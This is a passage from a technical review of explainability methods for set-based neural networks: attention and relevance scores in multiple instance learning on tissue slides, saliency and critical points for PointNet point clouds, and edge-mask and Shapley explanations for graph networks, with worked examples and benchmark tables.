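The tumour score is 0.2. The attention map highlights A most strongly, although A is evidence against a tumour. The leave-one-out scores differ from the terms because, when a patch is removed, the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1. Removing C, for instance, raises the score to 0.25, even though C is not evidence for or against a tumour, because the other patches gain its weight.

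Mean pooling is the extreme case, since it gives each element of the set 3, 3, 1 a weight of 1/3 regardless of its value. With more than two classes, a single attention map is used for all of them, even if a patch supports one class and counts against another. Models based on the Transformer also mix information between patches before the final pooling, so each pooling weight applies to a mixture of patches. *GCE-MIL* (2026) attributes the problem to training, which optimises the weights for classification rather than for the quality of the evidence they highlight.

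### Attention on sets with known answers

Nobody knows exactly which patches of a real slide should matter, so *Is Attention Interpretation?* (Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez, 2022) uses artificial bags of 250 elements. The elements were random vectors of four numbers, images of handwritten digits, or protein measurements of single cells from breast tumours. Depending on the rule, a bag's label indicated whether it contained any element of type 1 (classical), both types 1 and 2 (AND), or exactly one of these types (XOR).

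For each of the nine combinations, the researchers picked the five model configurations with the best validation accuracy and trained each one 100 times from different random starting points. They then measured how well the attention weights separated important from unimportant elements in positive bags, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They counted a configuration as bad if at least 10% of its runs scored below 0.65.

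| Data | Rule | Mean separation | Bad configurations | Poor explanations, single models | Poor explanations, ensembles of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | Classical | 0.75 | 1 of 5 | 5.3% | 0% |
| Vectors | AND | 0.59 | 5 of 5 | 69.3% | 15.3% |
| Vectors | XOR | 0.72 | 5 of 5 | 42.3% | 0% |
| Digits | Classical | 0.80 | 0 of 5 | 1.3% | 0% |
| Digits | AND | 0.69 | 2 of 5 | 12.3% | 6.0% |
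| Digits | XOR | 0.84 | 2 of 5 | 11.3% | 0% |
| Cells | Classical | 0.76 | 1 of 5 | 6.0% | 0% |
| Cells | AND | 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Cells | XOR | 0.77 | 3 of 5 | 10.7% | 0% |

The attention weights were usually informative, but accuracy was little help in identifying the cases where they weren't. On the vectors with the classical rule, every model reached 100% validation accuracy, yet the separation differed by as much as 0.74 between runs of the same configuration. The ensembles in the last column average the attention weights of 20 models from several configurations. Averaging 20 runs of a single configuration was less reliable and left the 5.3% in the first row unchanged.

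Weights can describe the model accurately and still score low, because the test counts every positive element as important. Under the classical rule, one positive element is enough to make a bag positive, so a model can ignore most of the others and still be right. The bags also contained large shares of each relevant type. Haab and colleagues found that the results held for other proportions except at extremes, such as when a type was very rare. A tiny metastasis on a slide of 10,000 patches may be such an extreme.

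### Relevance propagation and patch removal

In *xMIL*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) replaced hidden patch labels with evidence scores, which may be positive, negative or zero and may depend on the other patches. To estimate these scores, they adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output. The method divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, which keeps the total constant. At the pooling step, it treats the attention weights as constants, and patch k receives the share a_k h_k / Σ_j a_j h_j of each pooled feature's relevance.

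For the mean of 3, 3 and 1, this rule divides the output of 7/3 into 1, 1 and 1/3. For patches A, B and C, it returns −1, 1.2 and 0, which are the terms in the score. C gets 0 even though it dilutes the other patches, because it does so by changing their weights.

Hense and colleagues compared the method with several others, including "single", which gives the model a bag containing only one patch and uses the output as that patch's score. For the set 3, 3, 1, "single" gives scores of 3, 3 and 1 whether the model pools by sum, maximum or mean, so the scores cannot show how the model combines the elements.

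The first tests used bags of handwritten digits. In one task, a bag was positive if it contained two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 3 counted as evidence only alongside a 2 or a 4. Explanations scored higher when they ranked supporting digits highest and opposing digits lowest. On this task, a Transformer's attention scored 0.60, only slightly above the 0.54 for random scores, while the single-patch method scored 0.77 and relevance propagation 0.81.

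The authors then removed patches from real slides, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and tracked the probability of the correct class. A good explanation makes this probability fall quickly, which gives a small area under the curve. For the Transformer models the average areas were:

| Method | Tumour detection | Lung cancer subtype | HPV infection | TP53 mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
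| Attention | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Single patch | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

The model classified one head and neck tumour as negative for human papillomavirus (HPV) when it was positive. Relevance propagation showed evidence for infection along the tumour's border, where a pathologist found a high density of immune cells, and stronger evidence against infection inside the tumour. The single-patch scores were all between 0.95 and 0.97, even though the model's output for the whole slide was close to 0.

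In a larger comparison from March 2026, relevance propagation no longer came first overall. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) tested six methods in 60 settings, which combined ten datasets, two image encoders and three model types. They removed patches from the highest score down and from the lowest score up, then measured the area between the two curves. The single-patch method had the best average rank, 1.8, ahead of relevance propagation at 2.1 and Integrated Gradients at 2.8. Attention and two simpler gradient methods ranked between 4.4 and 5.9. Relevance propagation was still the best choice for Transformers. Integrated Gradients did much better than in 2024, possibly because the encoders, and perhaps the Transformer design, were different.

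The authors argue that removing patches avoids the usual problem of unrealistic inputs, because these models accept bags of any size. This is convincing for the first few removals, but towards the end of the curve a model trained on thousands of patches at a time receives only a handful. The single-patch method depends entirely on such small bags. Its success suggests that many of these models score patches largely independently, but the method can also fail badly, as it does on the HPV slide.

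Predictions of a continuous quantity also need a reference value, much like a baseline. For a score of DNA repair deficiency with a clinical cutoff of 42, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues trained the model to predict the difference from 42. A positive patch score is then evidence that the deficiency score is above the cutoff.

### Counterfactual weights and tests for selected patches

Other researchers have tried to repair attention during training. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, add a second set of attention weights to the model. Both sets use the same patch features and the same classifier. Training minimises

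L = L_cls + α L_diff + λ L_div.

The first term rewards correct predictions from the ordinary weights. The second pushes the two predictions apart on the true class, and the third keeps the raw attention scores u_k of the two branches close together. The second set of weights should then highlight the patches that would change the prediction if the model gave them more weight.

The experiments on bags of digits measured how well each method found supporting evidence, and how well it did on average across supporting and opposing evidence. For ordinary attention, reversed weights stood in for opposing evidence.

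| Task | Method | Supporting evidence | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive digits | Ordinary attention | 76.9 | 61.5 |
| Consecutive digits | Single patch | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Consecutive digits | Two sets of weights | 85.7 | 84.6 |
| Presence of 8, 9, both or neither | Ordinary attention | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| Presence of 8, 9, both or neither | Single patch | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| Presence of 8, 9, both or neither | Two sets of weights | 86.8 | 89.7 |

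In the second task, ordinary attention found the supporting digits as well as the new method did. It failed only on opposing evidence, which its weights cannot represent.

The results on slides are less clear. With a closeness measure based on cosine similarity, balanced accuracy on a breast tissue dataset rose from 38.2% to 43.1%. But the correlation between the two attention maps averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.63, so the second map's relation to the first varied greatly. With a measure based on absolute differences, the correlation was a steady −0.67, and accuracy was 40.8%. A correlation this negative doesn't look like the minimal change the method is meant to produce, although the raw scores behind the maps may still be close. The counterfactual also concerns the model's weighting, so it doesn't show how the tissue would have to differ for the diagnosis to change.

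In *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026) test whether a patch with high attention differs significantly from normal tissue, without changing the model. For each high-attention patch, they find the most similar patches in a collection from healthy slides, choose the most central of these as a reference, and measure the distance to it. An ordinary significance test is invalid because the data being tested also determine which patches are compared. Selective inference corrects for this by computing the p-value only over hypothetical data that would have led to the same selection. In simulations with a very strict attention threshold, a test that ignored the selection produced far too many false alarms, while the corrected test kept the false alarm rate near the intended 5%.

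On lymph node slides, the corrected test flagged 3.7% of 297 high-attention patches from healthy slides and 57.0% of 1,962 from slides with large metastases. With a standard Bonferroni correction, only 11.7% of the patches from slides with large metastases were flagged. The 43% that the corrected test did not flag are not necessarily errors, since a tumour slide also contains normal tissue that may receive high attention. The test set was small, with 30 healthy slides and nine with tumours, all from one medical centre. A significant result shows that the tissue is unusual, but the model's prediction may not depend on what makes it unusual, and the patch may even have counted as evidence against a tumour.

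### Pixel maps for images in a set

In *Convolutional Set Transformer*, Chinello and Boracchi (September 2025) call explainability in networks for sets "a largely unexplored research area" and present their network as the first with demonstrated support for it. This is surprising because Ilse and colleagues had already displayed attention weights, Haab and colleagues had measured those weights' failures, and Hense and colleagues had compared several methods on models with interacting patches.

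The claim is more plausible for maps that show which pixels inside one image matter in the context of the other images. Most slide methods score only whole patches. According to *SCALE* (2026), attention maps locate the evidence on a slide but don't show which tissue features drive the decision. But even pixel-level maps have a precedent, since Hense and colleagues cite earlier work that used relevance propagation to score pixels in sets of blood cell images.

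The Convolutional Set Transformer shares information between images while it is still extracting visual features. Each layer filters every image, summarises each result as a short list of numbers, and uses attention without position information to update each summary based on the others. It then adds each updated summary to the features of its image. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight a network's feature maps, can therefore produce a heatmap from features that already reflect the whole set. In one example, the task was to find the odd face out in a set where most people smile and wear hats. The network's heatmaps highlighted the regions that made a face unusual, while those for an ordinary Set Transformer were uninformative.

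In older designs, an image network processes each image separately before the set network combines them. Grad-CAM can reflect some context in these designs, because the gradients pass back through the set network, so the weights of the feature maps can depend on the other images. The feature maps themselves can't, which is a real limitation, but Chinello and Boracchi overstate it when they argue that Grad-CAM cannot show the effect of context.

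### Models built to be readable

Some designers restrict the model so that it gives patch scores without a separate explanation method. Additive multiple instance learning applies the classifier to each weighted patch and adds up the results, so the patch scores sum exactly to the output. Hense and colleagues found that this lowers accuracy when the label depends on combinations. On the task with consecutive digits, the additive model's area under the ROC curve (a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance) was 0.77, compared with 0.88 for ordinary attention pooling. On the five slide datasets in the comparison by Chraki and colleagues, the additive model was at most three percentage points behind.

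Even patch scores that add up exactly to the model's output cannot express a condition on combinations, such as a slide being positive only when two tissue types occur together. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring how closely a trained model's behaviour matches human-readable decision rules.

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Set Functions*, made the Deep Sets form itself easier to interpret. They used lattice networks, which interpolate between values stored in tables, and constrained chosen inputs so that raising them can never lower the output. On real data the models were about as accurate as Deep Sets and easier to debug. The constraint makes the direction of an input's effect predictable, but it does not fix the sign of a leave-one-out score. For example, the mean satisfies the constraint, so the mean of 3, 3 and 1 rises when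 the 1 is raised to 2, but it also rises when the 1 is removed.

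## Which points decide the class of a 3D point cloud

A single point in a 3D point cloud gives a model far less information than a single patch of a tissue slide. The point is evidence for a chair only when combined with the other points of a leg or backrest, and a slightly different point could usually replace it.

Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, introduced the network that most later work in this area tries to explain. It follows the Deep Sets design, with a maximum in place of the sum, so the order of the points doesn't matter:

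1. A small network h turns the coordinates of each point into 1,024 numbers, one per channel. It applies the same weights to every point and uses no information about the others.
2. Maximum pooling keeps the largest value in each channel.
3. A second network γ turns the 1,024 maxima into a score for each class.

On ModelNet40, a benchmark of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories, this basic version was 87.1% accurate. Average pooling reached 83.8%, and a recurrent network that read the points as a sequence reached 78.5%. An ordinary network that took all the coordinates as one long list reached 24.2%, or 45.0% if the points were sorted first. Sorting works poorly because no ordering of points in space is stable, so a tiny movement can move a point far along the list. The full PointNet adds two small alignment networks, which compute matrices from the whole cloud to adjust the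 coordinates and the features. They raise accuracy to 89.2%.

### Critical points

A point is critical if it supplies the maximum in at least one channel. Without ties, there are at most as many critical points as channels. Qi and colleagues prove that deleting any or all of the other points leaves the output unchanged. Adding points also leaves it unchanged if none exceeds the current maximum in any channel. In the paper's examples, the critical points roughly trace the object's skeleton.

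The proof assumes that h depends on one point at a time. The alignment networks violate this assumption because their matrices depend on the whole cloud. In the full PointNet, the points that supply the maximum in any channel inside the alignment networks must therefore stay as well.

An example with four points and three channels shows what the critical set leaves out. Suppose the score for "chair" is twice the maximum of channel 1 minus the maximum of channel 2. If those maxima are 5 and 6, the score is 2 × 5 − 6 = 4.

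| Point | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Critical | Change in chair score if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0 | Yes | −0.2 |
| B | 4.9 | 2 | 1 | No | 0 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 2 | Yes | +4 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes | 0 |

C is critical, but it is evidence against a chair. D is critical only because it wins channel 3, which the chair score ignores, though another class's score might depend on that channel. B loses channel 1 by 0.1, so it is not critical. If A is deleted, B replaces it almost perfectly, and the chair score falls to −4 only if both are deleted. The critical set is enough to reproduce the output, but it doesn't show whether a point counts for or against a class, it is the same for every class, and it omits points that narrowly lose a channel. In *InfoCons*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say the first two problems arise because critical points depend only on the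 part of the network before the classifier.

Gradients also miss near-winners, because a tiny movement of B changes no maximum and so its gradient is zero. Levi and Gilboa (2024) prove in *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks* that a network like PointNet with N points and F channels has at least N − F points with zero gradient. Many experiments use 1,024 of each, which makes this lower bound zero. Some points can still have zero gradient, because one point can win several channels and leave others with none. On a sample airplane, the gradients at the base of the wings were zero.

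### Approximating deletion by a small move

*PointCloud Saliency Maps* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines each point's contribution as the rise in the classification loss when the point is deleted. The loss is low when the network assigns a high probability to the correct class, so a point with a positive contribution helps the network classify the cloud correctly.

Testing every group of points this way would take far too many runs. Nor can one differentiate a deletion, since a point is either there or not. The method therefore moves the point towards the centre of the cloud. The idea is that points on the surface carry the shape, whereas the centre is in the same place for every cloud and should be uninformative. The calculation has four steps:

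1. Find the centre c by taking the median of the points' x, y and z coordinates separately.
2. Compute the distance rᵢ of each point xᵢ from c.
3. Obtain the gradient gᵢ of the loss L with respect to the coordinates of each point, which takes one backward pass for the whole cloud. The derivative along the line from the centre is ∂L/∂rᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − c) / rᵢ. Moving the point inwards by a small distance δ changes the loss by about −δ ∂L/∂rᵢ.
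4. Replace r by ρ = r^(−α), which grows as the point approaches the centre. By the chain rule, ∂L/∂ρᵢ = −(1/α) rᵢ^(1+α) ∂L/∂rᵢ. The factor 1/α is the same for all points, so the score is sᵢ = −rᵢ^(1+α) ∂L/∂rᵢ.

The experiments use α = 1. Take a point at (3, 4, 0) relative to the centre, with gradient (−0.2, 0.1, 0). Its distance from the centre is 5, the derivative with respect to that distance is (−0.6 + 0.4)/5 = −0.04, and the score is 25 × 0.04 = 1. With the larger gradient (0.4, −0.3, 0), the score would be 0, because that gradient is perpendicular to the line from the centre to the point.

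The rescaling gives more weight to points far from the centre. A linear estimate of the effect of moving a point to the centre is −r ∂L/∂r, and setting α = 1 multiplies this by r again. Li and colleagues observed that the highest scores cluster at the corners of objects, even in networks with very different designs.

To check that moving points is a fair substitute for deleting them, Zheng and colleagues generated thousands of pairs of clouds. They deleted 100 of the 1,024 points from one cloud in each pair and moved the same points to the centre in the other. PointNet predicted the same class for both clouds in more than 95% of pairs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because PointNet takes a maximum over points, which ignores duplicates. The 100 points at the centre therefore count as one, and the two clouds differ by a single point. The check also moved points all the way to the centre,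 while the score extrapolates from an infinitesimal move.

### Point-dropping experiments

The main test was to delete up to 200 of 1,024 points in order of their scores. When deleting the highest-scoring points, Zheng and colleagues recomputed the scores after every five deletions, because the importance of a point depends on which others remain. They tested PointNet and two successors that use information from neighbouring points. PointNet++ applies PointNet repeatedly to nested regions, and DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours. The accuracies on ModelNet40 were:

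| Network | Random points deleted | Lowest-scoring points deleted | Highest-scoring points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87–89% | 91.4% | 44.3% |
| PointNet++ | 88–90% | 91.1% | 58.5% |
| DGCNN | 89–91% | 91.3% | 64.2% |

For comparison, the researchers also deleted the points that supplied the maximum value in the most channels, again recomputing as they went. This lowered PointNet's accuracy to 58.1%, so deleting points by saliency score did more damage. The gap was wider on 3D-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits turned into point clouds, where PointNet's accuracy fell to 49.2% with saliency scores and 80.0% with the critical set.

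The improvement from deleting low-scoring points relies on the correct label, which nobody would have in use. The method computes the loss from that label, so it removes exactly the points that appear to count against the right answer.

Deleting the points chosen with PointNet also greatly reduced the accuracy of PointNet++ and DGCNN. This could mean that the networks rely on the same parts, or that the deletions make the object hard for any observer to recognize. The deleted points were usually clustered, and in some examples people also mistook what was left for a different object.

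### Where removed points should go

The centre of a cloud is less neutral than the saliency method assumes. When Li and colleagues placed all 1,024 points at the origin, PointNet classified the result as a guitar with 99.2% confidence. Moving the points of a chair's seat and backrest to the centre creates a new lump between the legs.

Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Surrogate Model-Based Explainability Methods for Point Cloud NNs*, avoid the lump by deleting the points, which is possible because pooling accepts any number of them. Mulawade, Garth and Wiebel (2025), in *XAI for Point Cloud Data Using Perturbations Based on Meaningful Segmentation*, keep the number of points fixed and move the removed ones onto a randomly chosen remaining point. In their example, they moved an airplane's wings onto a point in the tail in one test and onto a point in the fuselage in another. Both tests gave the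 same 16 classifier outputs.

They take this as support for their intuition that such points add no structure. But their classifier follows the PointNet design, and with maximum pooling the result is guaranteed. A copy of a remaining point can't raise any maximum, so moving a point there is exactly equivalent to deleting it. The two would differ under average pooling, since each copy would add weight to the chosen point.

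### Scoring regions instead of points

PointNet's accuracy falls by only 2.4 percentage points when half the points are missing and the rest are spread evenly, and by 3.8 percentage points when the missing half is random. Because removing scattered points has so little effect, several methods remove whole regions.

LIME3D, by Tan and Kotthaus, adapts LIME to point clouds. It divides the cloud into clusters by k-means, starting from points that are far apart. It then deletes random combinations of clusters and fits a linear model to the score for the predicted class, giving more weight to samples with fewer deletions. Each cluster's coefficient is its attribution. The standard setting uses 128 clusters and 1,000 samples.

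Methods were compared on 1,000 ModelNet40 objects by deleting the parts with the most positive scores, the parts with the most negative scores, or random parts. Each kind of deletion gives a curve. Once the random curve is subtracted from the other two, they should move in opposite directions, so the measure is the negative of their correlation, and 1 is ideal. With 15% of the points deleted, LIME3D scored 0.62, Integrated Gradients 0.48, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) −0.21 and plain gradients −0.57.

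Plain gradients probably did poorly partly because Tan and Kotthaus add up the values for the three coordinates of each point. For a gradient, this sum measures the effect of moving the point along the diagonal of the coordinate system, which has little to do with whether the point's presence helps. They attribute KernelSHAP's poor result to its emphasis on samples in which only single clusters remain, since these no longer resemble an object.

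Two other results limit what one can conclude from LIME3D. Using deletion instead of the usual replacement made little difference, since the full method scored 0.622 and an unmodified version of LIME scored 0.598. The linear model also explained only about 35% of the variation in the network's score. With one cluster per point, this rose to 88%, but that regression had more clusters (1,024) than samples (1,000), so the close fit is weak evidence for the model.

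Clusters can also hide evidence, because the positive and negative contributions of points in the same cluster cancel out. Their number and boundaries are arbitrary. When Mulawade and colleagues used k-means to divide a chair into three clusters, the top of the chair was the most important part. With 12 clusters, the most important parts were the front left corner of the seat and the bottom of a front leg.

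One method explains the classification using parts that people recognise, such as wings, tail, engines and fuselage. The predicted class selects one of 16 segmentation networks, which divides the cloud into these parts. A part's attribution is the absolute change in the class score when that part is removed, so it doesn't show whether the part raised or lowered the score. A second version keeps one part and collapses all the others, which measures how informative that part is on its own. Both versions depend on the segmentation networks, whose accuracy was between 65% and 80%. If the classifier predicts the wrong class, it also selects the wrong segmentation network.

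The evidence consists of worked examples, with no benchmark score. The most instructive example compares eight airplanes. The wings mattered most in the four with two engines, and the fuselage mattered most in the other four, which have four engines. After the wings of a four-engined airplane are removed, the two engines on each side still outline where the wings were. A low score for the wings therefore doesn't mean that the network ignores them, because the engines can partly substitute for them.

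### Scores from the network's own features

Levi and Gilboa score a point by adding up the absolute values of its channels just before pooling:

score(i) = Σ |hₖ(xᵢ)|,

where the sum runs over all channels k. In the example with four points, A gets 6, B 7.9, C 8 and D 6. The near-winner B now gets credit, since the score measures a point's potential to contribute rather than its actual contribution. But C, the evidence against a chair, comes first, because the score still has no sign and does not depend on the class.

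They deleted between 10% and 90% of the points, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. GDANet and RPC are two other point cloud networks.

| Method | PointNet | DGCNN | GDANet | RPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 68.7 | 55.6 | 59.4 | 66.1 |
| Critical points | 64.1 | 51.7 | 57.9 | 61.9 |
| Plain gradients | 62.0 | 50.6 | 54.4 | 59.7 |
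| Integrated Gradients | 59.5 | 41.4 | 48.7 | 56.6 |
| LIME3D, 128 clusters | 50.7 | 34.8 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| Feature magnitude | 39.2 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 43.6 |

Feature magnitude performed best on three of the four networks, and it takes almost no extra computation once the network has computed the features. LIME3D with one cluster per point scored 63.7 on PointNet, much closer to random order than the version with 128 clusters, even though using one cluster per point gave a better linear fit.

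Points with large features are not always useful. Levi and Gilboa found that stray points far from the object had larger features than ordinary points, and that networks in which these outliers received more of the total score were less accurate on corrupted clouds. In PointNet++, each point's features also mix in information from its neighbours. When Li and colleagues tested an earlier feature-based score by Levi and Gilboa on this network, accuracy fell rapidly as they deleted the points that the score ranked least important.

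InfoCons is designed for such networks. It trains a small additional network that assigns every feature z of an intermediate layer a mask value m between 0 and 1. The classifier then receives

m z + (1 − m) ε,

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as the features. Training rewards correct classification and penalises the information that gets past the noise, and a parameter β sets the balance between the two. If noise can replace a point's features without harming the prediction, that point gets a low score. Using noise instead of zeros keeps the masked features within a plausible range, which matters when each feature also describes a point's neighbours.

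For DGCNN on ModelNet40, Li and colleagues deleted the 500 highest-scoring of 1,024 points:

| Method | Accuracy after deletion | Seconds per cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, computed once | 89.9% | 0.05 |
| Saliency map, 20 rounds | 79.9% | 0.85 |
| Earlier feature-based score | 75.1% | 0.01 |
| InfoCons, computed once | 73.5% | 0.01 |
| InfoCons, 20 rounds | 63.7% | 0.29 |
| LIME3D, 1,000 samples | 45.2% | 4.54 |

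LIME3D was the most effective and the slowest. It has an advantage because its scores come from deleting points, which is also what the test does. InfoCons needs only one forward pass per cloud, but only after training the additional network and choosing β and the layer. On one Transformer-based network, when the layer was badly chosen, adjusting β and the size of the mask network did not produce a meaningful shape.

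The saliency map lowered accuracy much less here than in the earlier experiments. Zheng and colleagues reduced DGCNN's accuracy to 64.2% by deleting only 200 points, but here DGCNN kept 79.9% after 500 deletions. Zheng and colleagues recomputed the scores more often, and the networks may have been trained differently, so results from separate point-dropping studies are a poor basis for ranking methods.

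### Smoothing without a grid

Grad-CAM produces a coarse map for an image and enlarges it by interpolating between adjacent cells. This works because each cell corresponds to a region of the picture. A point cloud is stored as a list, and adjacent entries may lie at opposite ends of the object. Averaging them would mix unrelated points, and storing the same cloud in another order would change the result. Networks like PointNet++ also keep features for only some of the points, so the rest may have no value.

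Tayyub, Sarmad and Schönborn (2022), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Point Clouds using Gradient-based Visualisations*, avoid interpolating missing scores from neighbouring points. They compute scores for the points that the final features represent, remove those points by moving them to the centre, and run the network again to score others. They repeat this until every point has a score, then combine the results. However, the later scores come from a cloud that has already lost many of its points.

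InfoCons instead interpolates in space, giving each unscored point a weighted average of the scores of its three nearest scored points, with closer points counting more. This respects the symmetry, because distances don't depend on the order in which points are stored. It can still blur the boundary between two parts that lie close together, such as a cushion and the seat beneath it.

Scanning the same object more finely also makes the map rougher. Critical points have a score of 1 and all others 0, so wherever both kinds occur, the score must jump between some pair of neighbours. Levi and Gilboa show that if neighbours are at most a distance h apart, the steepness of the map is at least 1/h. Halving the spacing doubles this minimum.

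### What a fall in accuracy measures

Point density also affects how to interpret a deletion test. The original 3D-MNIST clouds have about 20,000 points each, of which Zheng and colleagues kept 1,024. Deleting 200 neighbouring points can remove an entire stroke of a digit from the smaller cloud but might leave only a small hole in the larger one.

Li and colleagues warn that accuracy may fall sharply only because deleting points makes the inputs unrealistic. Deleting random points is an inadequate control because it thins the object evenly, whereas deletions guided by most explanation methods remove compact pieces. Deleting randomly placed patches of the same size would be a fairer comparison.

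*MiSS* divides the cloud into regions and fills the gaps left by removed regions with patches from training objects, scaled and moved to fit. It then searches for the smallest group of original regions that preserves the prediction with a chosen probability. On ModelNet40, the selected groups preserved PointNet's predictions in 90.2% of trials, compared with 83.1% to 84.8% for four rule-based methods. For PointMLP, a more recent network, the figure was 87.0%, compared with 58.6% to 65.8%. On ShapeNet, another collection of 3D objects, the differences were at most about two percentage points.

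The comparison replaces missing regions in the same way *MiSS* does when it optimises its groups, so it gives little evidence of how the groups would perform if those regions were deleted. The guarantee that a group is the smallest possible also assumes that adding original regions to a sufficient group never makes it insufficient. This assumption can fail when a region is evidence against the class. In the four-point example, the chair score is 8 with only A, B and D, and adding C lowers it to 4.

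## Finding the subgraph behind a graph network's prediction

A graph records which nodes are joined by edges, whereas the points in a point cloud are related only through their positions. A graph network can therefore base its prediction on an edge even if the two nodes it joins carry no evidence on their own. For this reason, explanations of graph networks usually score edges or pick out a small part of the graph, called a subgraph.

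### One layer of message passing

A graph network updates the state of every node in layers. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, describe each layer as three steps:

1. For each pair of linked nodes, the network computes a message from their current states and, in some models, the type of link.
2. At each node, it merges the incoming messages with an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum.
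3. It computes the node's new state from the merged message and the old state.

A nitro group is a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens and to a carbon in the rest of the molecule. Suppose the message from an oxygen is 1 and the message from any other atom is 0. The nitrogen's messages add up to 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The update subtracts 1 and turns negative results into 0, so the nitrogen's new state is 1. If the model's output is the sum of the new states of all nitrogens, the output is also 1. Renumbering the atoms doesn't change the output, because neither sum depends on their order.

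If one oxygen moves from the nitrogen to the carbon, the molecule has the same atoms, but the nitrogen's messages add up to only 1 and the output is 0. The output therefore depends on how the atoms are bonded, and it is 1 only when both N–O bonds are present. In the original molecule, deleting either N–O bond lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each bond has a leave-one-out score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the output. Ying and colleagues give a similar example in which an edge matters only if another path completes a cycle.

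A graph with M edges has 2^M sets of edges, which is more than two billion for a molecule with 31 bonds, so a search for the best subgraph can't try them all. The search is smaller for a prediction about a single node, since after L layers the node's state depends only on nodes at most L steps away.

### Masks over the edges

GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph G_S that tells us as much as possible about the prediction Y:

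max H(Y) − H(Y | G_S),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is fixed, so the method minimises the model's uncertainty when it receives only G_S. Taken literally, this would also reward a subgraph that makes the model confident of a different class. The version that Ying and colleagues optimise in practice avoids this by naming the class y to be explained:

min over M of −log P(y | A ⊙ σ(M)) + penalties.

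Here A is the table of connections, M holds one adjustable number per edge, and σ converts each number to a weight between 0 and 1. One penalty keeps the total weight small, and another pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The program adjusts M by gradient descent, then discards the edges with low weights.

A second mask selects node features. It replaces a masked feature with a value drawn from the data, because a feature can be important even when its value is 0.

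During the optimisation, the model receives graphs that can't exist. If both N–O bonds have weight 0.75, the nitrogen's total is 1.5 and the output is 0.5, but no molecule has three quarters of a bond. The mathematical argument for using fractional weights assumes the network is convex. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't, but rely on their experiments, in which the optimisation often found good explanations.

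The penalties can also lead to different scores for equivalent edges. Suppose a prediction needs only one of two interchangeable bonds, so that weights p and q give an output of min(1, p + q). The weights (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) preserve the output equally well and have the same total, but the second penalty is lower for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The random starting values determine which of these two the program finds. Xu and colleagues measured how much the scores of interchangeable parts differed on three network architectures. The asymmetry was 0.14 to 0.17 for GNNExplainer and only rounding error for gradient methods. If the starting values are drawn independently from one distribution, renumbering the nodes doesn't change the probability of each explanation, but two runs can still give different explanations.

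GNNExplainer starts again for every prediction. PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead trains one small network on many graphs to predict the mask. For an edge between nodes i and j, it computes

ω_ij = MLP([z_i ; z_j]),

where z_i and z_j are the final node states from the model being explained, the brackets join them into one list, and MLP is the small network. A higher ω makes the edge more likely to be in the explanation. To explain a prediction about a node v, the list also includes z_v. Once trained, PGExplainer can score the edges of a new graph without further optimisation.

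### How PGExplainer can depend on node numbers

PGExplainer scores an edge by joining the states of its two nodes and passing the result to a small network. Luong, Da Silva and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ante-hoc Graph Explainer using Bilevel Optimization*, point out that it joins the states in the order of the nodes' indices, even though an undirected edge has no first endpoint. They warn that shuffling the nodes could change PGExplainer's performance drastically. For example, if the small network computes twice the first entry plus the second, an edge between nodes with states 3 and 1 scores 7 in one order and 5 in the other.

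The severity of this problem depends on the implementation. Many programs store an undirected edge twice, once in each direction. PGExplainer then scores both directions, and the two scores add up to 12 however the nodes are numbered. Xu and colleagues add the two scores before they select the top edges. The problem remains if a program stores each edge once, in index order, or reports the two directions separately.

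Luong and colleagues replace the joined list with the larger and the smaller value in each dimension, [max(z_i, z_j) ; min(z_i, z_j)]. The new list doesn't depend on the order of the nodes, but it loses information, because nodes with states (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same list as nodes with states (1, 1) and (0, 0). Adding the scores for both orders avoids this loss.

### Shapley values and walks

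*GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes SubgraphX as exploring subgraphs by Monte Carlo tree search, which searches more often in branches that have scored well so far. SubgraphX requires the result to be connected and rates each candidate by its Shapley value, treating the whole subgraph as one player. This is useful when parts of the graph affect the prediction only in combination. In the nitro example, if removing an atom also removes its bonds, the output is 1 only when the nitrogen and both oxygens are present. These three atoms get 1/3 each when scored separately, but the group gets the full 1 when scored as a single player. The carbon gets 0 either way. GraphSVX (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) also uses Shapley values but assigns them to individual nodes and features.

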